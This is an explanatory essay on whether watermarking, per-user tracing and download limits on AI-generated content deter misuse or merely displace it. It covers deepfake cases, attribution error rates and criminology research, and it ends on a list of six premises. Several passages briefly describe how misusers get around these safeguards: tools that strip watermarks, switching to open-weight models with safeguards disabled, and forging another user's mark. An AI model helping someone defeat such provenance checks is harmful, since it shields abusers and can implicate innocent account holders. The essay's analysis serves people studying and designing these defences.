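# Does making AI-generated content less portable deter misuse or displace it?

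## What it means to make generated content less portable

Someone who saves text, images, audio or video from a generative AI service can usually post it, sell it or send it anywhere. Some providers have made this harder by marking the output, recording which account requested it, or keeping it inside their own app. They do this sometimes to protect copyright and sometimes to reduce misuse, which here means deliberately using a tool to cause harm. How much misuse these measures prevent is an open question, because someone who meets an obstacle in one tool may switch to another.

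On July 7, 2026, an account on X posted a fake picture of Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, on life support in a hospital. The caption was a mock farewell and gave no hint that the picture was artificial. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) ran the image through OpenAI's public checking tool, which detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed and that OpenAI also puts in its images. By then the picture had gone viral on Reddit and X, and the watermark had survived people's screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Fact-checkers could therefore establish which company's tools had made the picture, but not who had asked for it. OpenAI states that its checker does not identify a file's creator or confirm that whoever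 posted it presented it in the right context.

Portability is how easily anyone can take an output from the service that generated it and use it elsewhere. An output is more portable if it can leave the service, keeps its value in the new place, and can't be traced to the person who made it. The McConnell picture met all three conditions, at least at first. Someone moved it from OpenAI's tools to X. A picture is valuable to a hoaxer if people believe it, and this one had no visible warning. Outsiders couldn't trace it to an account. The watermark reduced only the picture's value, and only once somebody checked for it.

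That delay matters because some hoaxes need to convince people for only a few hours, so a mark that someone must look for may be found too late. In December 2025 a picture on social media appeared to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a rail bridge in Lancaster, in the north of England. Network Rail stopped trains for safety inspections, as OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) records, and over 30 services ran late before engineers found the bridge intact. Nobody had verified where the picture came from when the law firm CMS discussed the case later that month in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025).

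### The kinds of restriction

A visible watermark is the simplest restriction, since viewers need no tool to see it. Google's Gemini puts its logo in the corner of images. OpenAI's video service Sora, which closed in April 2026, put a moving watermark on downloaded videos (*Sora 2 System Card*).

A hidden origin mark, such as SynthID, is part of the content itself, and only a detector can find it. In text, the mark lies in the choice of words. A language model picks one word at a time, often from several that would do equally well, and a random number normally decides among them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method in which a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but anyone who holds the key can test a passage for it. The test needs a fairly long passage, and it works poorly on code or strictly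 factual text, where the model has few free choices. Anthropic adds that nobody can trace the mark to a person, an organisation or a chat.

A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata that records how the file was made, usually in an open format called C2PA. The sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists the issuer, the model and the time of generation, but not the requester. Credentials can hold more detail than watermarks, but uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy them. For these reasons, OpenAI decided to use both, as it explained in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

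All of these can work without referring to the requester, and the law has pushed providers towards using them that way. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which CREATe quotes, requires providers to make synthetic outputs "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Providers can do this without recording anything about their customers.

Identity-bound output carries a sign that leads to the person or account that requested it. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every user of a service a unique watermark and embedding it in whatever that user creates. *TRACEMARK* (2026) applies the idea to edited photographs: the editing service passes the logged-in user's identifier to the program that adds the watermark. The sign can also be visible, as in the many Sora videos that carried watermarks with the creator's name, according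 to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) argues that per-user watermarks add to the account logs providers already keep, because the logs stay with the provider while a watermark remains in the output after it leaves. The paper also warns that an outsider who collects posts from a known account may learn to recognise its watermark, and could then identify that person's anonymous posts.

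Text can also be hard to reuse because of what it contains. A letter about one tenant's lease, landlord and broken boiler is useful to that tenant and nearly useless to anyone else. This lower portability is more a by-product of answering one person closely than a safeguard. *Panza* (2024), an email assistant that runs on its user's own computer and imitates the user's writing, is a step in this direction. Messages in the user's style are of little use to most strangers, but they are very useful to a stranger who wants to impersonate the user. Panza's developers concede that its low price may aid misuse, and they recommend digital signatures as a remedy.

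Personalising content to the requester should be distinguished from personalising it to a victim, which can make fraud more effective. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract money or passwords, in which the attacker writes from a hijacked account in its owner's usual style. Email authentication does not help much, because the account is genuine, and neither does training staff to look for generic warning signs. Watermarks may not help either. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that emails and social media posts offer too little signal for them. Such a message would probably fool few people other than its target, but the fraudster only needs to fool the target.

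The most direct restriction is to keep the output inside the service that generated it. Udio, a service that generates songs, settled a copyright lawsuit with Universal Music in 2025 and agreed to keep its users' songs in what PPC Land calls a "walled garden". heise online's *AI Music* reports that users could no longer download their songs, upload them to streaming services or put them in their own content, even for personal use. After complaints, Udio gave people 48 hours to retrieve songs they had already made, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. In July 2026 it added digital rights management, software that controls which devices can play a stream, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026). Udio's case is poor evidence about misuse, because the restriction was meant to settle a copyright dispute and the people who complained were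 ordinary customers.

### Refusals and access rules

Portability restrictions apply to output that a service has agreed to generate for a user it has agreed to serve. They differ from refusing requests and from limiting who may use the tool. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls limits on requests, such as content filters, "usage restrictions" and limits on who has access, such as identity checks on customers, "user restrictions". The paper treats traceable outputs separately, as a change to the misuse itself that makes it easier to respond afterwards and may discourage further attempts.

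The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs has used refusals, access rules and tracing. According to its *Safety* page, it refuses to clone celebrity voices and controls access by vetting customers when they sign up. An earlier version of the page also said that ElevenLabs could trace generated audio to the account that made it. The company says it tries to "maximize friction for bad actors" without lawful users noticing. Friction here means added effort, cost, delay or risk that makes an act harder but not impossible.

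A single measure can both restrict access and make users easier to trace. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, which kept some people out and left a payment record for those who used it. In January 2024 the company banned an account over a fake recording of President Biden that went out to voters in New Hampshire. According to Fortune (2024), Bloomberg had run the recording through the company's public classifier, which gave only a 2% likelihood that it was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Anyone relying on that test would have looked elsewhere for the source.

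### Where each measure touches the making of an abusive image

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, break the making of a sexualised fake of a real person into four steps. The abuser gets hold of a capable tool, obtains and uploads pictures of the target, generates the fake in private, and then distributes it somewhere public. Each step used to cost something. The measures described so far fall on different steps:

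| Measure | Part of portability it lowers | Step it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Value elsewhere | Distribution |
| Hidden origin mark | Value elsewhere, once someone checks | Distribution |
| Content credential | Value elsewhere, while the metadata survives | Distribution |
| Per-user mark | Freedom from a trail | Distribution, and generation if the requester knows about the mark |
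| Text fitted to the requester | Value to other people | None, since these steps concern images |
| Limit on download or sharing | Ability to leave | The passage from generation to distribution |
| Refusal | None | Generation, and sometimes the upload of source pictures |
| Access rule | None | Getting a tool |

Restrictions on portability don't affect the first two steps, collecting source pictures and choosing a tool. Someone who finds a mark on the finished image still has the source pictures and can choose a different tool.

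A portability restriction also does little when an image is generated in the same place it is shared. Grok, the chatbot that xAI has built into X, works this way. A user replies to somebody's photograph with a request for an edit, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. The audience is already there, so a ban on downloads would leave much of the harm in place. The request is also a public post under an account name, though the name may be a pseudonym. Fontana and colleagues still found sexualised images of this kind in about 3% of the public image-making conversations they sampled in February and March 2026. A visible link to an account did not stop those requesters, but we cannot tell from their sample how many others it deterred.

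### What a would-be misuser can do

A person who meets a restriction can give up, carry on with the mark in place, remove the mark, or move elsewhere.

People share AI-generated images with the generator's logo still visible more often than one might expect. In March 2026, X users circulated pictures that supposedly showed American soldiers captured by Iran, and PolitiFact noticed that some still had the Gemini logo in the corner. The people sharing them presumably missed the logo or thought enough viewers would miss it.

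Tools and services for removing watermarks tend to appear quickly. 404 Media reported that services offering to strip Sora's visible watermark were online by October 2025, within about a week of the app's launch. After Anthropic announced its text watermark, a developer released a tool that he says removes it.

Moving elsewhere can mean switching to another company's service or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Anderljung and Hazell note that users with full access to a model can often disable its safeguards, sometimes with trivial effort. An origin mark doesn't help against someone who has switched to a generator that doesn't add one. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) stresses this weakness even while reporting the watermark's success.

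Giving up is the hardest outcome to observe because it leaves no file behind. Some indirect evidence suggests that many misusers are not very determined. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that most involved easily accessible features and little technical skill. A modest obstacle still might not stop such people, because opening a different app takes no technical skill. The cases also came from media reports, which are likely to miss the more careful operators.

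Three terms from criminology help sort these outcomes. Deterrence is when a person refrains from an act because of its expected consequences or risk, and here it also includes people who give up because of the added effort. Displacement is when prevented misuse reappears at another place or time, against another target, or through another method, person or offence. Diffusion of benefits is when misuse also falls where nobody applied the measure. For example, people who hear that one image service traces its users might become wary of all such services. Moving to another tool is displacement, and so is removing a mark, because the misuser changes method even while staying on the same service. Continuing with the mark in place is neither deterrence nor displacement, but it may still do less harm than an unmarked fake would.

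Criminologists have measured how often offline crime moves elsewhere when someone blocks it. This is harder to measure for generated content, because a provider that counts abusive requests on its own service records the same drop whether its users gave up or went to a competitor.

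## How an output can be tied to the person who requested it

A per-user watermark links an output to the requester's account after the output leaves the service. To be useful, it has to identify the right account among perhaps millions, even after somebody has compressed or edited the output.

Jiang and colleagues at Duke University made the first systematic study of this idea. In their scheme, the provider assigns each new account a string of zeros and ones and stores it in a database. Whenever the account generates an image, a program called an encoder embeds the string by changing the pixels very slightly. To trace a suspect image, the provider uses a decoder to extract a string from it and compares that string with every one in the database. If the closest match agrees in enough positions, the provider concludes that the image came from its service and attributes it to that account. Otherwise,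 it treats the image as having come from elsewhere.

The decoder makes mistakes, so the provider has to decide how many matching positions are enough. Suppose the strings have 64 bits and the decoder reads each bit correctly 99% of the time. It will get all 64 right in only 53% of images, so a provider that required a perfect match would miss almost half of its own output. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, or at least 58 matching bits out of 64.

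The provider also has to give accounts strings that differ enough to tell them apart. An image that passes the threshold has at most six wrong bits. If every other account's string differs from the right one in at least 13 places, none of them can match the image as closely. Random strings don't guarantee this. Among 100,000 of them, the most similar pair differed in only eight places. The researchers therefore used a search that picks each new string to be unlike the existing ones. It took about 24 milliseconds per account, and the most similar pair then differed in 17 places.

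Tests of the scheme used images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, with 100,000 simulated accounts and 100 images for each. Even for the account with the lowest accuracy, the provider would have traced more than 94% of the images correctly, and fewer than 0.1% of accounts fell below 98%. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% with a million accounts. Ordinary JPEG compression did little to reduce accuracy until it was strong enough to spoil the picture as well. The scheme depends on the decoder staying secret, since someone with a copy can defeat the watermark without visibly harming the image.

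The study also ran the decoder on 1,000 images not made by AI, and almost none matched an account. This is reassuring but is weak evidence about a large service. With 100,000 accounts, chance alone should produce about one false match in two million images. A test of 1,000 would be expected to find none, so a rate this low has to be calculated.

### How often an unmarked item matches somebody

A decoder returns a string for any image, even a photograph that never passed through an AI service. The simplest assumption is that each bit of such a string is a fair coin toss. There are 2^64 possible 64-bit strings, or about 18 billion billion, and 83,278,001 of them differ from a given account's string in six places or fewer. The chance that an unmarked image matches that account this closely is therefore about 4.5 in a trillion.

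But a provider compares the image with every account, and each comparison adds another chance of a false match. With a billion accounts, roughly 0.45% of unmarked images would match somebody. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) also derives the general result that false attribution becomes more likely as the number of users grows.

Whether 0.45% is tolerable depends on how the provider uses the test. If the police bring in one image and already have other reasons to suspect a particular account, a chance match is very unlikely to mislead them. If a platform scans a million unmarked images, about 4,500 will be matched to people who had nothing to do with them. Scanning on that scale is realistic. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), who describe in *SynthID-Image* the Google DeepMind watermark used to identify the fake McConnell picture, expect decoders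 eventually to check most of the content shared on the web. A provider can reduce false matches by comparing each image against fewer accounts. With 1,000 suspects instead of a billion, the chance of a false match drops to 4.5 in a billion.

The provider can also change the threshold or the length of the string. The table uses the same coin-toss assumption for unmarked images. For marked images, it uses a decoder that reads 95% of the bits correctly, as might happen after some compression or resizing.

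| Matching bits required | Chance of matching one given account | Unmarked images that match any of a billion accounts | Marked images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 32 | 1.3 in a million | Practically all, with about 1,300 matches each | 7% |
| 58 of 64 | 4.5 in a trillion | 0.45% | 4% |
| 60 of 64 | 3.7 in 100 trillion | 0.0037% | 22% |
| 64 of 64 | 1 in 18 billion billion | 1 in 18 billion | 96% |
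| 116 of 128 | 7.8 in 100,000 billion billion | 1 in 13 trillion | 1% |

A stricter threshold on the same string reduces false matches but increases misses. Requiring 60 matching bits instead of 58 makes false matches about 120 times rarer, but the provider then fails to recognise more than a fifth of its own images. Doubling the string's length looks far better because it reduces both kinds of error.

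However, the decoder may read a longer string less accurately. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, for the 1% of accounts with the least accurate results, the decoder read 97% of the bits correctly when strings had 48 bits but only 84% when they had 80, which is below the 90% that the threshold requires. Gowal and colleagues describe a general trade-off between how much a watermark holds, how well it survives changes to the image and how invisible it is. Newer systems have eased this trade-off. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Thirty bits are enough to give a billion accounts different numbers, so there is plenty of room for redundancy. Google DeepMind's paper presents this capacity as a way to distinguish, among other things, between the companies that use its watermarking service. Whether a provider uses it to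 distinguish between individual customers depends more on policy than on engineering.

Real decoders favour some bits over others on unmarked images, which undermines the coin-toss assumption behind all these figures. Jiang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on false matches if each bit matched an account's string up to 55% of the time instead of 50%. With 100 million accounts, the limit was 6%, against 0.045% for fair coins. Applying their formula to a billion accounts gives an upper limit of 46%.

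These limits are pessimistic because they assume that every account's string is biased in the same direction as the decoder. If the provider draws the strings at random, the average rate hardly changes, but the errors become concentrated. An account whose string resembles the decoder's usual output for unmarked images would match repeatedly, and its owner would look like a repeat offender. Gowal and colleagues avoid the assumption by setting their thresholds on a large collection of real unmarked images. This seems the only defensible approach for a service that intends to act against individuals.

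### Images that pass through an editor

An AI editor may remove a watermark because it redraws the image, whereas compression leaves the image looking much the same. This matters for the sexualised fakes described earlier, which start from a real photograph. *TRACEMARK* trains its watermark encoder through the editor, so that the encoder learns which patterns survive. After the edit, the system identified the correct user out of 500 an average of 87.5% of the time.

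That is much weaker than the results for unedited images. It is also limited because the researchers trained a separate model for each kind of edit and evaluated it on images from the training pool. Performance also depends heavily on the editor. RoSteALS, an older watermark, identified the correct user out of 100 in 97.5% of images edited with one popular editor, but in 24.9% of those edited with another, which changed the images by a similar amount.

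The basic form of TRACEMARK has no threshold, so it always names the closest registered user, even for an image that carries no watermark. Its developers say that any real deployment would need a rule for rejecting unmarked images and unknown users.

### Text has less room for a name

An encoder can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixels in an image by amounts nobody notices. Text has only words to adjust, and changing most of them would change the meaning, so hidden text watermarks use choices that readers don't care about.

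The watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2026 is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A secret key and the last few words determine, for instance, whether "The weather today was cold and" continues with "overcast" or "grey". As the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explains it, the key and the recent words produce a number that is used to score each candidate word, and the model tends to choose one with a high score. The scores change with the preceding words, so the model doesn't favour "overcast" in general. Someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether a passage has more high-scoring words than chance would explain.

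The evidence builds up slowly as a passage gets longer. Suppose, to simplify, that every word is a choice between two equally good options, and that the favoured option appears 65% of the time in marked text and 50% of the time in other text. A marked passage of 20 words would average 13 favoured choices, but unmarked text has at least that many 13% of the time, so a count of 13 is almost no evidence of a mark. A marked passage of 200 words would average 130, and unmarked text reaches 130 in fewer than one in 50,000 passages.

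Evidence builds up even more slowly in factual text and code. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key can't affect the choice of word. When Claude only corrects the grammar of a customer's essay, nearly all the words are the customer's, and there may be too few corrections to detect the mark. But a translation is fully marked, because Claude chooses every word.

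Claude's watermark, which Anthropic introduced to meet the EU's marking duty, is designed as an origin mark, so two people who ask for the same letter get text with the same kind of pattern. A positive test means Claude was probably involved, but it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

A different design could identify the customer. *PURA* (2026) proposes a text watermark that can record the requesting user, the time and the model version. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) describe a way to embed an account number. They give each account a 24-bit number, which is enough for 16.8 million accounts, and expand it into a codeword of 127 or 200 bits. Any two of the 127-bit codewords differ in at least 35 places, so the account number can be recovered even if up to 17 bits are wrong. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes,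 a secret key and the previous token determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves. The model favours one half to encode a zero from the codeword and the other to encode a one. To trace a text, the provider works out which half each token came from and looks for the closest codeword.

On texts of 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, the method recovered the complete account number 99.8% of the time. An earlier method that is also fast did so 30% of the time. Another earlier method was more accurate than that one but took about eight hours to extract a 32-bit number from a single short text, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the new method.

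Those results come from Llama 2, a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Most people use models that developers have tuned to follow instructions, and Janas and colleagues found that these are harder to mark. On texts of 127 tokens, the version of their method that best withstands editing recovered 62% of account numbers from one tuned model and 76% from another. With 200 tokens, the figures rose to 91% and 97%. They attribute the difficulty to tuned models concentrating probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves the watermark fewer choices. The threshold in these tests allowed up to 1% of unmarked texts to match an account number, so a website that checks a million unmarked product reviews could get up to 10,000 false matches.

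A service with more accounts needs longer numbers to identify them. With 32 bits it could number over four billion accounts, but searching that many codewords takes too much computation for the method's main versions. The paper's proposed solution is to put half of the number in each half of a longer text, of about 256 tokens.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* that a watermark needs some minimum length of text to identify a user. Their result covers unedited text and watermarks that leave the overall distribution of a model's output unchanged, as SynthID-Text is meant to do. Identifying one of N users takes about log(N/δ)/h tokens, where δ is the tolerated chance of implicating any innocent user and h measures how much free choice the model has per token. With a billion users and a 1% chance of a wrong accusation, the provider needs about 37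 tokens if each carries one bit of free choice, like a coin toss. If the text is so predictable that each token carries a tenth of a bit, it needs about 365. The number of users matters less, because the required length grows only with its logarithm. Going from a million users to a billion adds about ten tokens at one bit per token.

Li and colleagues also prove that a provider can show some texts of middling length to be machine-made but can't attribute them to anyone. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that they could attribute practically every image they could detect. This is because their scheme recognises an image as the service's own only if it matches some account's string, which makes detection as demanding as attribution. A provider that uses one key for everybody can detect its output in shorter passages. A service that wants to trace users as well as label text would therefore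 benefit from using both a shared mark and a per-user mark, since with only the per-user mark it may be unable to recognise short texts.

### When the trail leads to the wrong person

Even when the provider finds the right account, it may not lead to the person who misused the output. Somebody who steals a password, or a relative or colleague who borrows a computer, can generate abusive images that carry the account holder's watermark. The watermark still identifies the account correctly in such cases. The TRACEMARK paper specifies that the recovered identity refers to whoever the service's records list as the requester, and doesn't establish authorship or ownership.

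Tying an output to its requester can identify someone who did nothing wrong, because the misuse often lies in what somebody else did later. A novelist might generate a picture of a collapsed bridge for a book cover and post it with an honest caption. If a stranger then reposted it as news, the watermark would lead to the novelist.

A forger can implicate an innocent person more deliberately, by putting the victim's watermark on content the victim never requested. An origin mark exposes only the provider to forgery, but a per-user mark exposes every customer. The risk depends largely on whether the watermark is the same in every image. If it is, someone who collects enough of the victim's images can learn the pattern. Jiang and colleagues report that an existing forgery technique works against several fixed watermarks. When they tried it on three watermarks that vary with the content, it failed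 on all 1,000 test images.

This is encouraging, but it was only one technique, and nobody can test against attacks that don't exist yet. People who publish a lot of AI-generated work under their own names are probably the most exposed, since they give a forger material to work with. *MetaSeal* (2025) argues that reliable attribution needs a watermark that depends on the content and that anyone can verify cryptographically. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the provider also keep a compact fingerprint of each image it generates, so that a suspect image must both carry the right watermark and resemble something the service made.

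Secrecy also matters, because outsiders who can read a watermark can use it to expose a customer's anonymous posts and to learn what to forge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* that one well-known image watermark always produces the same pattern for the same message. Their scheme mixes in a fresh random number each time, so two images from one account look unrelated to anyone without the key. In their tests, fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked images produced a false positive.

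Several users can also combine their outputs into one item, which may weaken each user's mark. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) defines schemes that should still identify at least one of the users.

### What an unforgeable watermark guarantees

Digital signatures are a standard cryptographic tool against forgery. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. However, a signature fails if a single character changes, while a watermark is supposed to survive small changes. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) try to combine the benefits of both. A passage passes their watermark test only if it is close to text the model produced with the secret key. Even a forger who can study as many marked texts as he likes and run the test himself has no practical way to write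 something substantially different that passes.

Their scheme also has a property they call recoverability, which means that when a passage passes the test, the test returns the original text it came from. This is useful because closeness is a crude standard. If a forger takes a customer's harmless paragraph and replaces a word with "not", or swaps one person's name for another's, the result may be libellous and still close enough to pass. Anyone who compares it with the original can see what changed.

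The guarantee covers substitutions, where one word or character replaces another, but not insertions or deletions, which are a normal part of editing. Lin and colleagues also accept that no single definition of closeness is likely to match people's judgement of who deserves credit or blame for a text. If a provider gives each customer a key, an unforgeable watermark can show that a passage derives from text made with that customer's key, but not which person made the request.

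### Marks compared with the provider's own logs

A provider that logs every request and response may be able to trace an output without a watermark, by searching the log for the suspect text and seeing which account received it. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) treats such a log as the ideal against which to judge watermarks, because it contains exactly what the model generated.

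Even a perfect log can mislead, because a user can tell a model to copy out a given text, which the log then records as the model's output. Song and Shahabi worry mainly about people who would do this on purpose, for instance to make a page of *The Hobbit* look as if it came from a chatbot. It could also happen innocently, if someone who receives a threatening letter pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a clean copy to give to the police. A simple search of the log would then trace the threat to its victim. Song and Shahabi's remedy is to disregard any response that the model was very likely to give, given the prompt. A text watermark like Claude's has this protection built in, because copying word for word leaves the model no choice of words in which to embed the mark.

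Logs also have practical drawbacks. They contain private conversations, so keeping them creates obligations under data protection law and legal risks if they leak. Some business services promise their customers not to keep prompts or responses. To let outsiders check texts themselves, the provider would have to give them access to a growing record of what everyone has asked. With a watermark, the provider needs to keep only the key and the list of accounts.

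Images are also harder to look up than text, because a cropped or compressed copy no longer exactly matches the stored original. The fingerprints described by Gowal and colleagues are meant to identify such copies, but false matches become more common as the collection grows, and storage costs rise. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect providers to delete fingerprints after a time. A watermark in the image remains readable as long as the provider keeps the decoder and the account list.

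In practice, the two methods complement each other. TRACEMARK's developers intend the watermark to lead the service back to its request records, which may show the prompt, the uploaded photograph and the time. If the records also show where the login came from, they could help clear someone whose account was stolen, which the watermark alone could not do. A per-user mark adds most when the log can't be searched for the item, as with a heavily compressed picture, or when the provider has deleted the content but kept the account list. It adds little when the provider already keeps full logs and receives an exact copy. The requester can't see the log or a hidden mark, and knows about them only if the provider discloses them.

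## When a traceable output would deter someone

A hidden mark can help a provider catch someone, but it can't discourage a person who doesn't know about it. Even people who know about it may ignore it if they expect no consequences. Deterrence depends more on what would-be misusers believe than on the decoder's accuracy. Criminologists have studied such beliefs for decades in burglars, drunk drivers and obscene phone callers.

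Situational crime prevention tries to reduce crime by changing the immediate opportunity for it instead of the offender's character. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines the approach as measures that target a very specific kind of crime, change the setting in a systematic and lasting way, and make the crime seem harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable to a wide range of offenders. Clarke helped develop it at the British Home Office, where researchers had noticed that whether a youth ran away from a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background.

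The approach assumes that offenders want ordinary things such as money, status, sex or excitement, and that they choose whether to commit an offence by weighing it up, often hastily and with poor information. Clarke separates the decision to get involved in a type of crime, which can take a long time, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which depends mostly on immediate circumstances. A restriction on portability is unlikely to change whether a man wants to humiliate his former partner, but it might change whether he generates a picture of her tonight from an account in his own name.

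Clarke also insists on treating narrow types of crime separately. In one British city, burglars who wanted cash and jewellery walked to older houses near the centre, while those who wanted televisions drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Researchers recommended more secure entry points for the older houses and more visible parking places in the suburbs. "AI misuse" is a much broader category than burglary, so there is probably no single answer to what deters it.

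### Which aim each restriction serves

*Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* (Cornish and Clarke, 2003) sorts 25 crime prevention techniques under five aims: raising effort, raising risk, reducing reward, reducing provocation and removing excuses. Cornish and Clarke added provocation to Clarke's earlier list after the criminologist Richard Wortley argued that a situation can create the urge to offend as well as the opportunity.

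The table matches the restrictions on generated content to these aims. The comparisons in its last column draw on the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Restriction | Main aim | Nearest established technique |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on download or sharing | Raise effort | Screening exits, as with electronic tags on shop goods |
| Per-user mark that the requester knows about | Raise risk | Reducing anonymity, as with identity cards for taxi drivers |
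| Visible watermark | Reduce reward | Denying benefits, as with ink tags on clothes |
| Hidden origin mark or content credential | Reduce reward, once somebody checks | Identifying property, as with marked vehicle parts |
| Text fitted to the requester | Reduce reward for other people | No close match |
| Notice that the output will identify the requester | Remove excuses, and raise perceived risk | Alerting conscience, as with signatures on customs declarations |

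A per-user mark identifies the person who may have done wrong, so it is closer to a taxi driver's identity card than to property marking such as a cattle brand, which identifies the owner. The identity card works partly because the driver knows that passengers can read it. None of the restrictions does much about provocation. The nearest relevant technique is the rapid repair of vandalism, which discourages imitators. For generated content, the hosting site would have to take down fakes quickly.

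Cornish and Clarke also describe three idealised offenders. A predatory offender has few scruples and has already decided to offend, so only effort, risk and reward matter to him. A mundane offender is mostly law-abiding, with a conscience and a reputation to protect, but he sometimes cheats on his expenses or drives drunk. He needs an excuse to offend, and a timely reminder may take it away. A provoked offender reacts to pressure or frustration.

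Telling users that their output identifies them might work on a mundane offender as both a threat and a reminder. A predatory offender would care only about how likely the threat is to be carried out. The wording also matters, because Cornish and Clarke warn that petty or unenforceable rules can antagonise even mundane offenders.

### Getting caught matters more than the punishment

Research on ordinary crime suggests that harsher penalties do little to deter people, while a higher chance of getting caught does more. Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews evidence for both claims. In Florida, offenders face much heavier penalties once they turn 18, but a careful study of individual records found almost no drop in offending at that age. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply. Fraud changed less, presumably because visible policing had done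 less to control it. Much misuse of generated content resembles fraud more than robbery, so it may also be harder to deter.

Nagin attributes most of policing's deterrent effect to officers whose presence prevents an offence, which he calls their sentinel role. He finds much less evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. A watermark mainly helps catch people afterwards. It can serve as a sentinel only if users think of it while deciding what to do.

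Getting caught must also have consequences that people want to avoid. In one experiment, people who owed court fines were more likely to pay when they faced a short but highly certain jail term. Those consequences can also come from outside the courts. Nagin notes that an arrest alone can make someone lose the respect of family and friends, as well as social and economic standing, and that these losses may far exceed the official penalty.

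The perceived risk of getting caught often has only a small effect on behaviour. *Perceptual Deterrence*, by the social psychologist Tyler (2024), cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. It also reports an estimate that a risk has little or no influence on behaviour until it reaches about 30%. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls the certainty of getting caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment, but this compares two effects that could both be modest.

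These findings concern the risk people perceive, which can differ greatly from the actual risk. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until drivers realised the police still caught few of them. Apel (2022), in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, likewise concludes that people revise their estimates of risk in response to their own experience and other people's.

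This explains why a secret mark can't deter anyone at first, and why a mark that nobody reads eventually stops deterring people. Someone who has posted a dozen fakes without hearing from anybody has good reason to think the next one is safe. A secret mark could start to deter people after a few well-publicised cases, but by then it would no longer be secret. A provider might deter some users for a while by falsely claiming to trace its output, though they would probably find out in the end, as the drivers did.

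### What happened when phones displayed the caller's number

The phone number is probably the closest precedent for an identity-bound message. In the late 1980s, New Jersey Bell introduced Caller-ID, which displayed the caller's number, and Call Trace, which let a customer pay $1 to have the last caller's number recorded for the authorities. *Deterring Obscene Phone Callers* (Clarke, 1990) compared 57 exchange areas that offered both services with 155 that offered neither. Between the summers of 1988 and 1989, cases taken on by the company's Annoyance Call Bureau fell by at least 25% in the areas with the services and by about 4% in those without. Since cases didn't rise in the areas without the services, callers had apparently not switched to victims there.

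In an earlier trial in Hudson County, fewer than 1% of customers subscribed to Caller-ID in the first six months, yet the bureau placed a third fewer "traps", devices that recorded incoming numbers on a victim's line. A caller dialling at random would have reached a subscriber less than once in a hundred calls, so if the callers were deterred, they must have greatly overestimated the risk. Clarke worried that the effect would fade as callers learned the real risk, as it had after Britain introduced the breathalyser.

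But the bureau had counted cases rather than calls. Cases could have fallen because customers who saw a number confronted the caller themselves, or because staff suggested Caller-ID to people who would previously have got a trap. Customers used Call Trace 23,728 times in October 1989, so unwanted calls had not disappeared. Clarke concluded in 1990 that only a survey of customers could establish whether calls had fallen. But his 1997 book describes the result as a reduction of about 25% in the calls themselves, which is more than the original study could show. An AI provider that counts only complaints about its output would also be unable to tell whether misuse had fallen.

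Providers of generated content have to choose between options that resemble Caller-ID and Call Trace. A visible name resembles Caller-ID, because everyone who receives the output learns who requested it. Critics of Caller-ID pointed out that it could reveal the whereabouts of a woman calling from a refuge. A hidden mark that only the provider can read resembles Call Trace, which gave the caller's number only to the authorities. The two services arrived together, so Clarke couldn't tell which had the greater effect.

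### What has to be true

The argument that a traceable output will deter a particular misuser rests on six premises:

1. The misuse requires the output to leave the service.
2. The tie to the requester survives.
3. Somebody checks for it and can act on the result.
4. It leads to the person responsible.
5. That person knows this beforehand and cares.
6. There is no cheaper way to get the same result.

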